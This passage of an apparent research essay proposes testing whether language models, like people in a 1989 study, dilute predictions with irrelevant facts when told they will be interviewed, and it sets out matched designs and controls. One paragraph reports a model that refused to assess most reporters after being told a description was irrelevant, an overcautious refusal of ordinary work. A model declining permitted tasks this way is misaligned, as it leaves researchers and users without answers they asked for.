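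By December 2026, searches of preprints and the wider web had found no experiment that did this while also adding irrelevant facts. The nearest thing to an accountability instruction is in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), where models assessed how reliable various reporters were. Telling the models that their assessments would be scored, without giving them evidence of whether the reports were true, made the results worse in most cases. This instruction is closer to outcome accountability than to the 1989 interview, and the experiment didn't test dilution.

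When researchers in the same study told one model to treat a reporter's description as irrelevant, it declined to assess between 63% and 93% of every group, including reporters without a description. An accountable model might likewise refuse to predict Robert's grades, so a test of dilution would have to count refusals rather than drop them.

### A matched experiment

A model version of the 1989 experiment would keep its four sets of information: the student's hours of study alone, or with neutral, supporting or opposing facts. In half the prompts, experimenters would tell the model, before giving any facts about the student, that a researcher will interview it about the kinds of information it used. In the other half, they would promise that its answers are confidential and untraceable. In both conditions, the model would write its impressions of the student at a set length, then predict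 the student's grade average.

The result to look for is an interaction. With *E* for a prediction's distance from 3.0, the people in 1989 showed extra dilution of

$$(E_{\text{hours only}}-E_{\text{neutral added}})_{\text{interview}}-(E_{\text{hours only}}-E_{\text{neutral added}})_{\text{no interview}}$$

$$=(0.62-0.11)-(0.575-0.315)=0.25$$

grade points. As in 1989, the supporting facts would help to show whether a model that became more moderate was being cautious or making more use of everything it read.

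Fixing the length of the impressions keeps the amount of writing equal but lets its content change. Experimenters can then swap the texts, which is impossible with people. They would paste impressions written under the interview announcement into prompts that promise confidentiality, and have the model make only the prediction. If these predictions still show the extra dilution, the announcement works by changing what the model writes. Tetlock and Boettger could only look for this statistically. A condition with direct answers would show whether the announcement has any effect without written impressions. With models that always reason, experimenters would have to keep the effort level constant and record the number of tokens, since an announced interview might also lengthen the hidden reasoning.

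The facts themselves need changing because the original study is well known. A model may have read about Robert and could reproduce the published result or avoid it. Using many new students with new habits would reduce this risk.

A second task could avoid relying on people's opinions about relevance. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) told participants about a series of thefts with two suspects, and how probable each type of clue was if each suspect was guilty. Neutral clues were equally likely whichever suspect was guilty (a likelihood ratio of 1). People still changed their stated probability after 76.3% of neutral clues, often returning to 50%, and the average change across all neutral clues was 14 percentage points. When a message saying there was no new information replaced the neutral clues, the average change was 5 points. The study did not vary accountability,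 but an interview announcement would be easy to add for both people and models.

The wording of the announcement should also vary. Announcing an interview about the kinds of information used may suggest using several kinds, so some prompts should instead announce questions about whether the prediction was right. Others should state that a program picked the facts at random, which would weaken the argument that somebody must have mentioned the tennis because it was relevant.

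Models may also show no dilution in the first place. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), neutral evidence about patients did not change predicted risk over 4,545 updates. In such a model, an interview could create dilution but couldn't magnify or reduce it, so experimenters should include some tasks on which the model already shows dilution.

Researchers should give people and models the same tasks at the same time, because the 1989 result is uncertain. If a model ignored the interview announcement and nobody had retested people, researchers couldn't tell whether the model differs from people or the human pattern never existed.
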